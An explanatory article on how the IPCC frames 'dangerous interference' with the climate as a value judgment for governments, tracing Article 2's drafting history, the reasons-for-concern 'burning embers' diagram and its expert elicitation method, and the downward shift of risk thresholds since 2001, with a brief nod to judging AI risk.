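# How the IPCC treats "dangerous interference" with the climate as a value judgment, and what this offers for judging AI risk

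## What does Article 2 say, and who decides what is dangerous?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews knowledge about climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. On 9 May 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* describes as the world's first climate change treaty. It entered into force in March 1994, and nearly every country is now a member. Article 2 sets the treaty's objective of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". "Anthropogenic" means caused by people. The treaty does not define "dangerous".

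The IPCC holds that scientists can supply evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that the decision is a value judgment, because evidence alone cannot settle what matters, how much it matters, or what is acceptable. Deciding which risks from artificial intelligence are unacceptable requires the same kind of judgment, and the IPCC has spent three decades working out how to divide such decisions between experts and governments.

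### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. It publishes its assessments mainly in long reports, the first five of which came out between 1990 and 2014. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or reducing emissions. A Synthesis Report then combines the three. More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on the Fifth Assessment Report, according to *Summary report, 27 October* (2014) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental meetings.

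The IPCC (1995) explained its procedure in the foreword to the Second Assessment Report, "because of much misinformation and misunderstanding on the subject". Governments and organizations nominate experts. The officers of each working group pick a writing team for each chapter, usually three to six people, at least one of them from the developing world. Tens of outside experts comment on the draft, and then governments do. If the team cannot reconcile two well-founded views, it is supposed to set out both.

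Governments then meet to consider the finished text. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with some authors in the room, and can change it only with those authors' agreement. The chapters behind it run to hundreds of pages, so governments only "accept" them, which in IPCC usage means that the chapters and the summary are consistent with each other. Governments also approve the Synthesis Report. So when an approved IPCC text leaves the judgment about danger to governments, they have themselves agreed to that wording.

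### The text of Article 2

The first of Article 2's two sentences, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, sets the goal of stabilizing the concentrations of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and doing so at a level low enough to avoid dangerous interference with the climate. It also applies to later agreements under the convention, such as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Holding emissions steady does not achieve the goal, because concentrations, the amount of gas that has built up in the air, keep rising as long as people emit carbon dioxide faster than oceans and forests absorb it.

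The second sentence requires the world to reach the safe level soon enough to meet three conditions, on ecosystems, food and economic development. The speed of change therefore matters as well as the final amount. Article 1 defines the "adverse effects" of climate change as those with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, economies or human health. The IPCC's *UNFCCC Article 2* (2007) treats this definition as guidance on which impacts are relevant, but somebody still has to decide which effects are significant.

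Each of the three conditions has a part that researchers can measure and a part that they cannot.

Under Article 2, ecosystems must have time "to adapt naturally to climate change". Ecologists can estimate how fast a tree species spreads, how fast the climate it needs is moving, and at what rate of warming the species falls behind, but they still need to know what counts as adapting. In 1995 the IPCC reported model projections in which a doubling of carbon dioxide would change the broad vegetation type on about a third of the world's forested area. Entire forest types might disappear while new mixtures of species established themselves. One person could call that natural adaptation because plants still grow there, and another could call it the loss of a forest. The IPCC faced a similar problem in August 2010, when its leaders met in Liège to plan how the next assessment would handle Article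 2. Christopher Field, co-chair of Working Group II, suggested looking at the protection of "iconic species", among other things. The IPCC's *Progress Report of the Cross Working Group Consultation on Article 2* (2010) records "significant debate" over the value judgment involved in choosing them.

The second condition is that "food production is not threatened". Suppose agronomists find that crop yields in some region fall 10% at a given level of warming. Other researchers can test this empirical finding by repeating the field trials and checking the models, and perhaps show that the true figure is 6% or 14%. But nobody can check whether food production is "threatened" without first choosing a standard for what counts as a threat.

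Suppose the world grows 100 units of grain, 90 in cool regions and 10 in hot ones. Warming raises the cool regions' harvest by 5%, to 94.5 units, and cuts the hot regions' harvest by 10%, to 9, so world production rises to 103.5 units. Someone who judges by the world total will conclude that warming has not threatened food production, but someone who asks whether each community can still feed itself may conclude that it has, especially if people in the hot regions are too poor to buy the surplus. The two agree on every number, so a better crop model would not settle their disagreement. They would also have to choose a baseline (today's harvest, or what a larger population will need) and decide how likely a loss must be before it counts and whether to measure it before or after farmers switch to hardier varieties.

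Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, raised the same difficulty in a note for the Liège meeting. He wrote that the world might have enough food overall while falling incomes and poor local harvests left particular communities without adequate nourishment.

The third condition, that economic development can "proceed in a sustainable manner", is the hardest to define. Economists can estimate growth, poverty and the cost of storm damage, but people who favour sustainability disagree about what should last. Some mean particular things, such as a species or a fishery. Others mean the general capacity to produce, and assume that substitutes will be found for whatever is lost. Participants at Liège noted that cutting emissions may be a prerequisite for some kinds of sustainable development, but that some ways of cutting them might take money away from it. A government could therefore cite this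 condition to argue for either faster or slower cuts.

### Where the wording came from

Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, traced the text through negotiating records and interviews with participants. The idea of a limit is older than the treaty, and early versions were numerical. In the late 1980s, an international expert advisory group proposed that warming should not exceed 0.1°C per decade, based on how quickly forests and coastlines could adjust. Later work added a ceiling of one or two degrees in total.

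The Dutch government took up this work and proposed keeping climate change within "tolerable limits". At a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in November 1989, most negotiators accepted this approach, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer, and the conference added language to that effect. The Noordwijk Declaration contains all three conditions now in Article 2, almost word for word.

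The phrase about dangerous interference came from the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva a year later, and Oppenheimer and Petsonk give Austria much of the credit. The Austrians had been closely involved in the ozone treaties and had noticed that neither set a measurable long-term objective for the atmosphere that would constrain later bargaining over interim targets. They were determined that the climate treaty should have one. In 1991 Austria proposed a level of greenhouse gases that "minimizes risks to ecosystems", which is arguably stricter than avoiding danger. The negotiators settled on a combination of the Noordwijk and Geneva texts.

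The treaty's negotiators put off choosing a number or a date, probably in part because the science was limited and countries were reluctant to commit to large emission cuts. Nobody published a full simulation of the climate's response to emissions that change over time until 1988, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, noted only that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require cuts of 60% or more. Countries were negotiating near-term emission targets separately, based on what seemed feasible, and the most that industrialized countries accepted in the treaty was to "aim at" returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. Any strict number in Article 2 would have implied cuts far beyond that.

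Ten years later, countries were no closer to agreement. Developing countries objected to any discussion of Article 2 that might lead to caps on their emissions, and the United States joined them in calling such talks "premature". The evidence did not point to a single limit either. The abstract of the published version of *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* reports that specific examples of dangerous change suggested limits from 1 to 4°C of warming. The lower limits protect the most fragile things, such as coral reefs, so choosing among the examples means deciding what to protect.

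### The IPCC's answers in 1995 and 2001

The IPCC first took up the question in the Second Assessment Report. In response to a July 1992 resolution by the World Meteorological Organization's executive council, the panel added Article 2 to its programme, held a workshop in Fortaleza, Brazil, and wrote a synthesis of information relevant to interpreting the article. Representatives of 116 governments attended the December 1995 session in Rome that approved the synthesis line by line.

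In that synthesis, the IPCC described determining which concentrations are dangerous as a challenge for "the policymaker". Its own task was to provide "a sound scientific basis" for interpreting dangerous interference. It also gave a practical reason for going no further: it was "not yet possible to link particular impacts with specific atmospheric concentrations". A reader in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that better science would answer the question.

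The Third Assessment Report made that reading much harder to defend. Its Synthesis Report answers nine questions based on submissions by governments (IPCC, 2001). The first asks what scientific, technical and socio-economic analyses can "contribute" to determining what dangerous interference is, which implies that somebody else will determine it. Watson, Albritton and colleagues (2001) answered in *Climate Change 2001* that the sciences can provide essential information and evidence, but that the decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". They said these judgments should take account of development, equity and sustainability, as well as uncertainty and risk. IPCC authors have returned to this passage ever since.

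The same answer goes on to explain why no single threshold will suit everyone. What counts as dangerous varies between regions, because the local impacts differ and so does the capacity to cope with them. It depends too on the capacity to cut emissions. Attitudes to risk are also likely to differ from country to country and from one generation to the next. Watson and colleagues define the risk of an event, in its simplest form, as

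risk = probability × magnitude of the consequence

and they add that no single unit, such as money, captures all the risks that climate change presents. The report therefore sorted the evidence into five "reasons for concern", broad categories of risk that it left separate instead of adding them up.

The same Synthesis Report still seemed to treat dangerous interference as partly a question for research. It noted an essential lack of knowledge about what dangerous interference is and asked for comprehensive investigations. This is compatible with treating danger as a value judgment, since a government that wants to judge the danger to its coast first needs to know how far the sea will rise. But better knowledge would not remove the need for that judgment. Oppenheimer and Petsonk add a legal obstacle, which is that the IPCC regards defining "dangerous" as outside its powers.

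### The 2004 concept paper

The fullest account of who should judge what is in a concept paper written to help plan the Fourth Assessment Report (2007). The IPCC had made Article 2 a theme for all three working groups and asked Anand Patwardhan, Stephen Schneider and Serguei Semenov to write the paper. A background document by the IPCC (2009) reprints much of it. The three describe risk as the probability that events occur and call assessing it "a scientific function", while choosing which risks are acceptable and how to respond to them is a matter of "political value judgments". In their view, IPCC authors could evaluate the range of possible outcomes under different policies, with the uncertainties, but should not try to evaluate whether those outcomes are acceptable.

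Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov broke the analysis of danger into four steps:

1. Identify the key elements of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or a monsoon.
2. Trace how changes in them affect human well-being.
3. Establish which outcomes for human well-being are critical.
4. Calculate the temperature, sea level or rate of change at which those outcomes would occur.

They classed the first, second and fourth steps as scientific, and wrote that value judgments "often play essential roles" in the third. The calculation in step four can't be done until somebody has completed step three.

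The paper's example of the Greenland ice sheet illustrates this division with numbers. The Third Assessment Report had put the regional warming that would destabilize the ice sheet at roughly 3°C. If that figure were exact, the probability of instability, P, would jump from 0 to 1 as warming passed 3°C, and a government that wanted to keep the ice sheet would know where to stop. Because models are not exact, P rises gradually instead, from about 0.1 at 1°C of warming to about 0.9 at 5°C in the paper's illustrative figures. Scientists can draw this curve, and with more research they can make it steeper. But the curve alone can't settle whether to stop at 1°C and accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the ice sheet, or to allow more warming and accept a larger chance. That also depends on how bad the loss would be, what it would cost to avoid it, and how much risk people are willing to run.

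Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov expected virtually all policymakers to find the collapse of a major ice sheet unacceptable, because of its scale and because nobody could reverse it. But a small island state might find a modest rise in sea level unacceptable while another country could cope with it, so political bargaining sets the threshold in such cases. For outcomes with winners and losers spread widely, Patwardhan and colleagues thought a comparison of costs and benefits could inform part of the judgment.

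The division of labour is clearer for probability than for consequences. Under the IPCC's 2001 formula, an assessor must also state the magnitude of the consequence, which requires a unit of measurement. To address this, Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov recommended that authors report harm separately in money, lives, quality of life, lost species and effects on equality before combining any of these, and that they leave a "traceable account" of how they combined them. They also conceded that in practice setting acceptable risk levels is "a complex mixture of positive and normative processes", meaning that it involves questions of both fact and value.

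The paper also contains a version of the rule, which the IPCC applies to all its work, that the panel should provide information that is "policy-relevant, without being prescriptive". Under this rule, an author may report what a given level of warming would do to harvests, or what a given cut in emissions would cost, but may not recommend a warming limit or an emissions cut. In his note for Liège, Pachauri is stricter and asks for an assessment "totally devoid of any value judgement".

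### From 2007 to 2014

The Fourth Assessment Report kept the 2001 position but was more explicit about who does the judging. Its Working Group II volume divided the interpretation of Article 2 into a scientific assessment of which impacts go with which levels of greenhouse gases, and a "normative evaluation by policy-makers" of which impacts are significant enough to count as dangerous. Final responsibility lies with the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's member states. Their answer can change as scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities change.

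Working Group III put the point more bluntly, calling any judgment on dangerous interference "necessarily a social and political one" (IPCC, *Article 2 of the Convention and mitigation*, 2007). The same sentence adds that, whatever the judgment, stabilizing concentrations at any level requires large cuts in emissions. So although danger is a value judgment, scientists can still work out what follows from each possible answer, and sometimes all the answers share a consequence. The IPCC (2007) also acknowledged that choosing which vulnerabilities are "key" necessarily involves values, so values enter before the final judgment about danger.

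At Liège in 2010 Thomas Stocker, co-chair of Working Group I, repeated that his group could not define dangerous climate change, and that governments had to make that judgment with the help of scientific knowledge. The IPCC nevertheless tried to collect the evidence relevant to Article 2 in a box for the next Synthesis Report. An early draft of the box, *Information relevant to Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, never became approved text. It kept to the established position that calling a level of risk dangerous takes value judgments as well as risk assessment, and so it did not call any level dangerous.

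Governments considered the box in Copenhagen in late October 2014. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes three days of talks in a side group, with disputes over whether to mention a warming limit of 1.5°C and complaints that the text neglected adaptation and sustainable development. On the final afternoon, the United States, the European Union, Japan and several others had reservations about using the authors' latest version even as a basis for discussion, while Saudi Arabia, Bolivia, Venezuela and China wanted to accept it as it stood. Raman (2014), in *No consensus on key messages from IPCC to UNFCCC*, gives the dispute over the box as one reason the session overran by a day. Pachauri eventually proposed dropping the box, and the governments agreed. They had been arguing over which facts to present alongside the word "dangerous" and had not come close to deciding what it means. They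 replaced the box with a single sentence saying that the report includes information relevant to Article 2.

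## How do the reasons for concern and the burning embers diagram work?

The Third Assessment Report (2001) drew each of its five reasons for concern as a vertical column beside a temperature scale. Each column is white at the bottom, where there is little warming, and changes through yellow to red further up, which gave the chart its nickname, the "burning embers" diagram. Later reports have kept the same five categories so that readers can compare assessments.

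### The five categories

The latest version of the diagram is in the IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the 2022 Working Group II report. It measures warming from the average for 1850–1900 and defines the five reasons for concern roughly as follows:

1. Unique and threatened systems are natural or human systems that climate confines to a small area and that have some distinctive property, such as species found nowhere else. Coral reefs are the most prominent example. Mountain glaciers and the Indigenous peoples of the Arctic also belong here.
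2. Extreme weather events harm people, property and ecosystems through heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfire and coastal flooding. Extreme heat that used to come once in 50 years becomes about 14 times as likely at 2°C of warming and 39 times as likely at 4°C.
3. Distribution of impacts covers harm that falls disproportionately on particular groups. Models project that climate change will put another 8 to 80 million people at risk of hunger by the middle of the century, nearly 80% of them in Africa and Asia.
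4. Global aggregate impacts are those that researchers can add up worldwide in a single unit, such as money, lives or species lost. The total mass of animals in the ocean, for instance, falls by about 5% on average for each degree of warming.
5. Large-scale singular events are abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes in a whole system, often known as tipping points. The disintegration of an ice sheet is one example.

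These categories overlap. The death of a coral reef is the loss of a unique system, and it also adds to the global loss of species and fishing income counted under aggregate impacts.

### Why the IPCC does not add the columns up

Anyone who summed the five columns would therefore count some of the same damage twice, and would have to decide how much each kind of damage matters. As Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, the 2001 authors warned that aggregate analyses "treat gains for some as cancelling out losses for others", and that the weight of each impact in a total is "necessarily subjective". They gave the distribution of impacts its own column because a world total can hide what happens in poorer countries.

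The colours rank levels of risk, so red is worse than yellow, but nothing in the definitions makes it twice as bad. Suppose that at some temperature one column is purple (the highest level, which the IPCC added in 2014) and another is yellow, and that under a different policy both would be red. If yellow counts as 1, red as 2 and purple as 3, both outcomes average 2 and look equally bad. If the levels count as 1, 4 and 9 instead, on the view that harm accelerates, the first outcome averages 5 and the second 4, so the first looks worse even though the evidence is the same. Marbaix and colleagues used the first scale to average 121 other columns that the IPCC has drawn for particular regions and systems, and they concede that any such scale gives partly arbitrary results.

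For the same reason, the diagram does not rank the five concerns by importance. It does let readers compare how sensitive each one is to warming. The column for unique systems turns red at a lower temperature than the one for aggregate impacts, so reefs and sea ice suffer serious damage with less warming than the world as a whole. Whether a reef matters more than a given loss of global income depends on values, and Marbaix and colleagues note that this is true of the relative importance of risks in general.

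### What each colour means

The 2001 diagram used three loosely defined colours. The Fifth Assessment Report (2014) rewrote the definitions and added purple as a fourth level. The 2022 report kept the definitions of white and yellow and defined red and purple more fully.

| Colour | 2001 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Neutral or small impacts or risks, whether negative or positive | No associated impacts that are detectable and attributable to climate change | As in 2014 |
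| Yellow | Negative impacts for some systems, or low risks | Impacts that are detectable and attributable to climate change with at least medium confidence | As in 2014 |
| Red | Negative impacts or risks that are more widespread, greater in magnitude, or both | Severe and widespread impacts | Severe and widespread impacts, judged high on one or more criteria for key risks |
| Purple | Not used | Very high risk on all the criteria for key risks | Very high risk of severe impacts, with significant irreversibility or persistent hazards, and limited ability to adapt |

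The criteria for key risks are the size of the harm, its likelihood, its timing and people's ability to respond.

Under the 2001 wording, two authors could agree on all the evidence and still colour a column differently, because "more widespread" does not specify how widespread. The 2014 wording based the boundary between white and yellow on detection and attribution, which researchers can test. Detection means showing that something has changed by more than natural variation would explain, and attribution means showing that climate change helped to cause it. By the 1980s, for example, when the world had warmed by about 0.5°C, observations already showed changes in some weather extremes at the global scale. The 2022 diagram puts the middle of the white-to-yellow transition for extreme weather at that level of warming.

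Some judgment remains even here. Setting the bar at "medium confidence" is a choice, and a stricter bar would keep the columns white up to higher temperatures. White also means only that nobody has shown an impact, which may be because nobody has measured it. Authors also have to decide what evidence counts. For the aggregate column in 2022, they did not yet have strong evidence that climate change had cost lives and livelihoods globally, but they decided that regional evidence of such losses was relevant to where the transition began.

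Placing the boundary between yellow and red, by contrast, requires a standard of severity, and the colour definitions do not give a numerical one. Researchers can measure how much coral has died, but that measurement alone does not determine whether the loss is "severe".

Moving from red to purple depends on two further standards, irreversibility and the ability to adapt. Irreversibility is partly factual, since an extinct species does not come back, but authors must still decide how much irreversible loss is "significant". The ability to adapt depends on engineering and biology, and also on how much expense and disruption people would accept. A sea wall may be technically possible but cost more than a town is willing to pay.

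The IPCC told the experts who set the 2022 boundaries, in their briefing material, that values "determine the importance of a risk" and can differ between people, communities and cultures. The experts still had to agree on one set of temperatures for the whole world. O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues reproduce the briefing material in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*.

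### How the authors make a column

For most of the diagram's history, authors reviewed the published studies and settled the colours by discussion. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) reviewed this practice and recommended a standardized, transparent process of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments when the evidence alone does not settle a question. The IPCC's 2019 special report on land had already used a formal protocol, and the 2022 team adapted it. The protocol draws on the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing everyone else's, and on the similar Sheffield Elicitation Framework.

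Three facilitators ran the 2022 exercise. They assigned a team of IPCC authors and subject experts to each reason for concern and sent each team definitions, summaries of the report's findings and tables of relevant studies, which the facilitators had converted to a common temperature scale. Team members could add literature and were instructed to use their own knowledge as well as the tables. At an introductory meeting, each team agreed on which risks belonged in its column and what level of adaptation to assume.

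In the first round, the experts worked alone. For each of the three colour changes in a column, they gave the lowest and highest temperatures at which the transition might happen, and a best estimate, defined as the temperature that the true transition was equally likely to fall above or below. They also stated their confidence in each answer and gave their reasons. A facilitator then compiled the answers without names and sent them round.

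In the second round, participants defended their answers openly in an online discussion and worked towards a consensus. The protocol required them to take the view of a "Rational Impartial Observer", an imagined outsider who has heard all the evidence and has no stake in anyone's first answer. The two rounds took about four to six weeks. Chapter authors who had not taken part then reviewed the results and changed none of the temperatures.

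For some columns, individual experts had answered only for the risks they knew best, so one person might have judged coral and another sea ice. In the second round, the group had to combine these answers into a single set of temperatures. The IPCC refuses to add the five columns together, but each column already combines different kinds of risk, and the published method gives no formula for combining them.

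The IPCC uses "high confidence" to mean that the evidence is robust and that experts largely agree about it. Experts can often raise their confidence by making a less precise claim, just as a forecaster can be surer that it will rain this week than that it will rain on Tuesday. For the aggregate column, they had medium confidence that the change from red to purple happens between 2.5°C and 4.5°C, but low confidence in a narrower best estimate of 2.7–3.7°C. A reader who looks at the confidence rating but not the width of the range will misjudge how much the experts know.

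The record of all this has improved. Before the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC did not publish the numbers behind the diagram. Marbaix and colleagues had to rely on temperatures read off the printed figures, which introduces an error of about 0.1°C. Explanations are harder to recover. Some chapters tie their reasoning to each transition, while others scatter it over many pages, and in some cases the details may be out of reach for anyone without the elicitation records. For the five reasons for concern in 2022, the numbers, the reasoning and the list of studies are all public. O'Neill and colleagues give these consensus values, in degrees of warming, with the best estimate in brackets:

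| Reason for concern | White to yellow | Yellow to red | Red to purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.4–0.7 (0.5), very high confidence | 0.7–1.2 (0.9), very high | 1.2–2.0 (1.5), high |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5–0.7 (0.5), very high | 1.0–1.5 (1.2), high | 1.8–2.5 (2.0), medium |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.7–1.0 (0.8), high | 1.5–2.0 (1.8), medium | 2.0–3.5 (3.0), medium |
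| Global aggregate impacts | 1.0–1.5 (1.3), medium | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.5 (2.7–3.7), medium |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.7–1.0 (0.9), high | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.0 (none given), low |

Confidence mostly falls from left to right, because judgments about yellow depend largely on what has already happened, while judgments about purple depend on projections and on how well people will cope.

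### Reading one column: unique and threatened systems

The column for unique and threatened systems has the best evidence, so it is a good place to see the limits of that evidence.

The change from white to yellow begins at 0.4°C. Scientists first detected climate impacts on coral reefs in the 1980s, when the world had warmed by about that much and Arctic sea ice was already shrinking. The transition ends at 0.7°C, roughly the warming of the 1990s, because by then researchers had also recorded damage to mountaintop ecosystems and to species that depend on sea ice. The best estimate for the transition is 0.5°C, with very high confidence. Dating the damage, attributing it to climate change and looking up the temperature at the time are empirical steps, but deciding how many damaged systems it takes to turn the whole column yellow is a value judgment. In 2014 the IPCC had pointed to attributed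 impacts on at least one ecosystem, one physical system and one human system, though another group could reasonably have asked for more.

The change from yellow to red runs from 0.7°C to 1.2°C, with a best estimate of 0.9°C and very high confidence again. Most of the evidence is a record of things that people have observed:

- Half the coral in the shallow reefs of the northern and central Great Barrier Reef died in 2015 and 2016. In 2018 the number of new corals settling there was 11% of the long-term average.
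- The area of Arctic sea ice in late summer and autumn was 25% smaller in the 2010s than in 1979–1988.
- Drought killed up to 20% of trees in parts of western North America and Africa between 1945 and 2007.
- Scientists have attributed the first extinctions to climate change, including that of the Bramble Cay melomys, a small Australian rodent.

These findings are empirical, and so is their link to about 0.9°C of warming, the level at which much of the damage to coral and sea ice occurred. Classifying the damage as "severe and widespread" is a value judgment. Few people would call the death of half the coral on much of the world's largest reef system minor, but someone who reserved "severe" for the complete loss of an ecosystem could accept every figure in the list and put the boundary higher, perhaps at 1.5°C. The "very high" confidence rating would not show that this person was wrong, because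 robust evidence and agreement among experts are not evidence for the experts' standard of severity.

The change from red to purple starts at 1.2°C, has a best estimate of 1.5°C and finishes at 2°C, with high confidence. This assessment relies more on projections, in which reefs decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and the Arctic Ocean becomes practically free of ice in some Septembers between 1.5°C and 2°C. In one study of 34,000 insect species, 6% lose more than half of their climatic range at 1.5°C and 18% do at 2°C. These projections are less certain than the observations, but they are still empirical claims, because other scientists can check the models and later measurements can contradict them.

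Purple also requires a limited ability to adapt, and here the empirical and evaluative steps are hard to separate. It is an empirical claim that a protected area cannot save a mountaintop species once the climate it needs has disappeared from the mountain. The authors also judged that protecting and restoring ecosystems on a global scale was infeasible, partly because this would compete with food production for land. That is a forecast about what societies would give up, and it depends on assumptions about which sacrifices are realistic. The last step is wholly evaluative, because the authors had to decide whether the losses were severe and irreversible enough to put the column at the top of the scale.

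By this reading, the column is fully red and begins to turn purple at 1.2°C. Marbaix and colleagues put average warming for 2014–2023 at about 1.2°C.

### Objections to the design

The most obvious complaint is that the vertical axis shows only global average temperature. People and ecosystems experience local weather, so authors have to translate between the two, which adds uncertainty. The axis also leaves out the speed of warming, which matters because one test in Article 2 is whether ecosystems have time to adapt. Warming of 2°C looks the same on the diagram whether it takes one century or five. O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2017), in *IPCC reasons for concern regarding climate change risks*, largely accepted the point. They kept global temperature for the main diagram and proposed companion diagrams with other measures, such as the rate of warming and the acidity of the ocean.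 The IPCC had already drawn a few columns against sea level or carbon dioxide in 2014.

The colours also don't show when harm would occur. An ice sheet may take centuries to melt after the world becomes warm enough to make that inevitable. In 2022 the IPCC printed the columns next to a graph of possible temperature paths, so that readers could estimate when the world might reach each level. It also took timing into account when assigning the colours, treating risks that unfold over very long periods as less concerning than imminent ones, except for very large changes, especially irreversible ones. This is sensible, but it is also a value judgment about how much the distant future matters, and the colours don't show it.

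Others object to who does the judging. IPCC authors choose the evidence, set the boundaries and review the result, and a different group might reach a different answer. The teams were small, with five to ten names listed per column. Rachel Warren, one of the three facilitators, is also listed for three columns and led one of the teams, although the lists do not separate the people who answered the questions from the facilitators' own subject experts.

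The defence of the diagrams is mostly about procedure. Zommers and colleagues argue that an explicit and systematic process makes them more comparable and credible. The anonymous first round should stop a senior figure from steering everyone else, and written reasons let outsiders see where they disagree. The protection against senior influence is weaker in the second round, where participants know who is speaking. The published table also gives only the consensus, so readers cannot tell from it how far apart the experts were at the start. The method was also not easy for everyone to use. A draft of the 2022 chapter on Central and South America included a diagram, but it was later removed because of reported difficulties with the elicitation.

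The experts' judgments can be partly checked against each other. Marbaix and colleagues averaged the 121 regional and system columns and found that the typical risk went from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2–2.3°C. This is close to the 2022 columns for distribution and for aggregate impacts, which other teams had produced, though Marbaix and colleagues allow that some of the match may be luck. The match suggests that the small teams did not stray far from the rest of the literature. But all of the columns come from IPCC authors using much the same definitions, so the match can't show whether other people would share those authors' idea of "severe".

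Each column fades gradually from one colour into the next. A long fade can mean that risk increases slowly over that range, or that it increases sharply at some point the experts cannot locate. A government deciding how close to go to a threshold would want to know which. Risk can also keep growing within the red band without the column changing, and there is no level above purple. Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The IPCC now publishes the start, end and (usually) best estimate of each transition, and prints a confidence rating beside it. Readers can use these numbers instead of the shading, but they still cannot tell from them whether a long transition reflects a slow increase in risk or uncertainty about where a sharp increase occurs.

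The assumption about adaptation may matter most when using the diagram to set policy. The 2022 columns assume little or no adaptation beyond today's, which the IPCC describes as fragmented, local and incremental. If people adapt more, the columns overstate the danger. For deaths from heat, one study that the IPCC cites puts the change to high risk at 1.5°C in a world that finds it hard to adapt and at 1.8°C in one that adapts better. Marbaix and colleagues find that, across the human risks assessed with ambitious adaptation, the typical change to high risk starts after about 0.5°C more warming and finishes after about 1°C more. Even the smaller shift is about as large as the gap between the 1.5°C and 2°C limits that governments argue over.

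The authors reply that a fixed assumption shows what warming does by itself, and that the text beside each column discusses what adaptation could achieve. In their 2017 review, O'Neill and colleagues also sketched a version of the diagram in which the colours depend on how vulnerable people are. Authors have since split the columns by level of adaptation for just over a quarter of the specific risks they have assessed, but not for the five reasons for concern.

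The columns also leave out harm from the response to climate change. If countries grow fuel crops on a vast scale to cut emissions, they may raise food prices and destroy habitats. The IPCC excluded such effects from the 2022 diagram to keep the link between warming and risk clear. Its 2019 land report included columns for fuel crops, with the area planted on the vertical axis instead of temperature.

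## Why have the assessed risk levels moved to lower temperatures since 2001?

Authors have redrawn the burning embers diagram four times since 2001, and each version has put serious risk at lower temperatures in at least some columns. Martin (2014) summarized each update as "it's worse than we thought". This may be because researchers have found more damage, but authors have also changed the temperature scale, the colour definitions and the assumptions about adaptation, and they may have changed their minds about what counts as severe.

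### The boundaries on one scale

The 2001 chart measured warming from 1990, when the world was already about 0.6°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Its temperatures therefore need 0.6°C added to match the 2022 chart, which measures warming from 1850–1900. The 2014 assessment used the 1986–2005 average as its baseline, which it also put at 0.6°C above the nineteenth-century level, so high risk at 1°C becomes high risk at 1.6°C. The figures from 2018 and 2022 need no conversion.

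After the IPCC left the diagram out of its 2007 report, Smith, Schneider and colleagues published the next version in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the IPCC "reasons for concern"* (2009). They concluded that smaller temperature rises than estimated in 2001 would have significant consequences. *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* lists the temperatures that Marbaix read off the 2001 and 2009 diagrams.

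For later reports, the IPCC's 2022 chapter restates many of the older judgments. The early figures for large-scale singular events come from Greenpeace's *After purple, will we be heading towards black?*, a campaign page that uses the comparison Zommers and colleagues published in 2020. Temperatures in the table are degrees above the nineteenth-century level, with the best estimate in brackets. A dash means the 2022 chapter gives no separate figure.

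| Column and boundary | Earlier figure | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, white to yellow | below 0.6 in 2014 | already passed | 0.4–0.7 (0.5) |
| Unique and threatened systems, yellow to red | about 1.6 in 2014 | 1.5 | 0.7–1.2 (0.9) |
| Unique and threatened systems, red to purple | about 2.6 in 2014 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.2–2.0 (1.5) |
| Extreme weather events, white to yellow | by 0.6 in 2014 | – | 0.5–0.7 (0.5) |
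| Distribution of impacts, white to yellow | 0.5–0.8 in 2014 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.7–1.0 (0.8) |
| Distribution of impacts, yellow to red | 1.6–2.6 in 2014 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.5–2.0 (1.8) |
| Global aggregate impacts, white to yellow | 1.6–2.6 in 2014 | ends at 1.5 | 1.0–1.5 (1.3) |
| Global aggregate impacts, yellow to red | about 3.6 in 2014 | 1.5–2.5 | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) |
| Large-scale singular events, yellow to red | about 5.5 in 2001 | starts below 2 | 1.5–2.5 (2.0) |

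The red boundary for large-scale singular events has fallen furthest, by about 3.5°C in two decades. Since 2014, the biggest fall in the table has been for global aggregate impacts, where the red boundary is about 1.6°C lower, and nearly all of that change came in the 2018 report. For unique systems, the purple boundary has dropped by about 1.1°C and the red one by 0.7°C. The boundaries for the distribution of impacts have moved much less, and the yellow one is 0.2°C higher than it was.

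Some of the apparent movement on the printed charts comes from colour added in 2022. Before then, the IPCC had not assessed the change from red to purple for extreme weather, distribution or aggregate impacts, mostly because there was too little research on that much warming. The 2022 chart has purple in all three columns, so it looks far more purple than the earlier charts, but these columns had no earlier purple boundary that could have moved to a lower temperature.

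### What evidence the authors gave

The 2014 report placed the red boundary for unique systems at 1.6°C because of expected damage to sea ice, reefs and threatened species. The 2022 report placed it at 0.9°C, largely because of damage that had already happened. Much of the coral evidence comes from the marine heatwaves of 2014–2017, when the world was about 0.9°C warmer than in 1850–1900. Every country in the tropical Pacific reported mass bleaching, in which overheated corals lose the algae that feed them, and most of these bleaching reports date from those years. The heatwaves came too late for the 2014 report, and the damage they caused is hard to reconcile with a boundary at 1.6°C.

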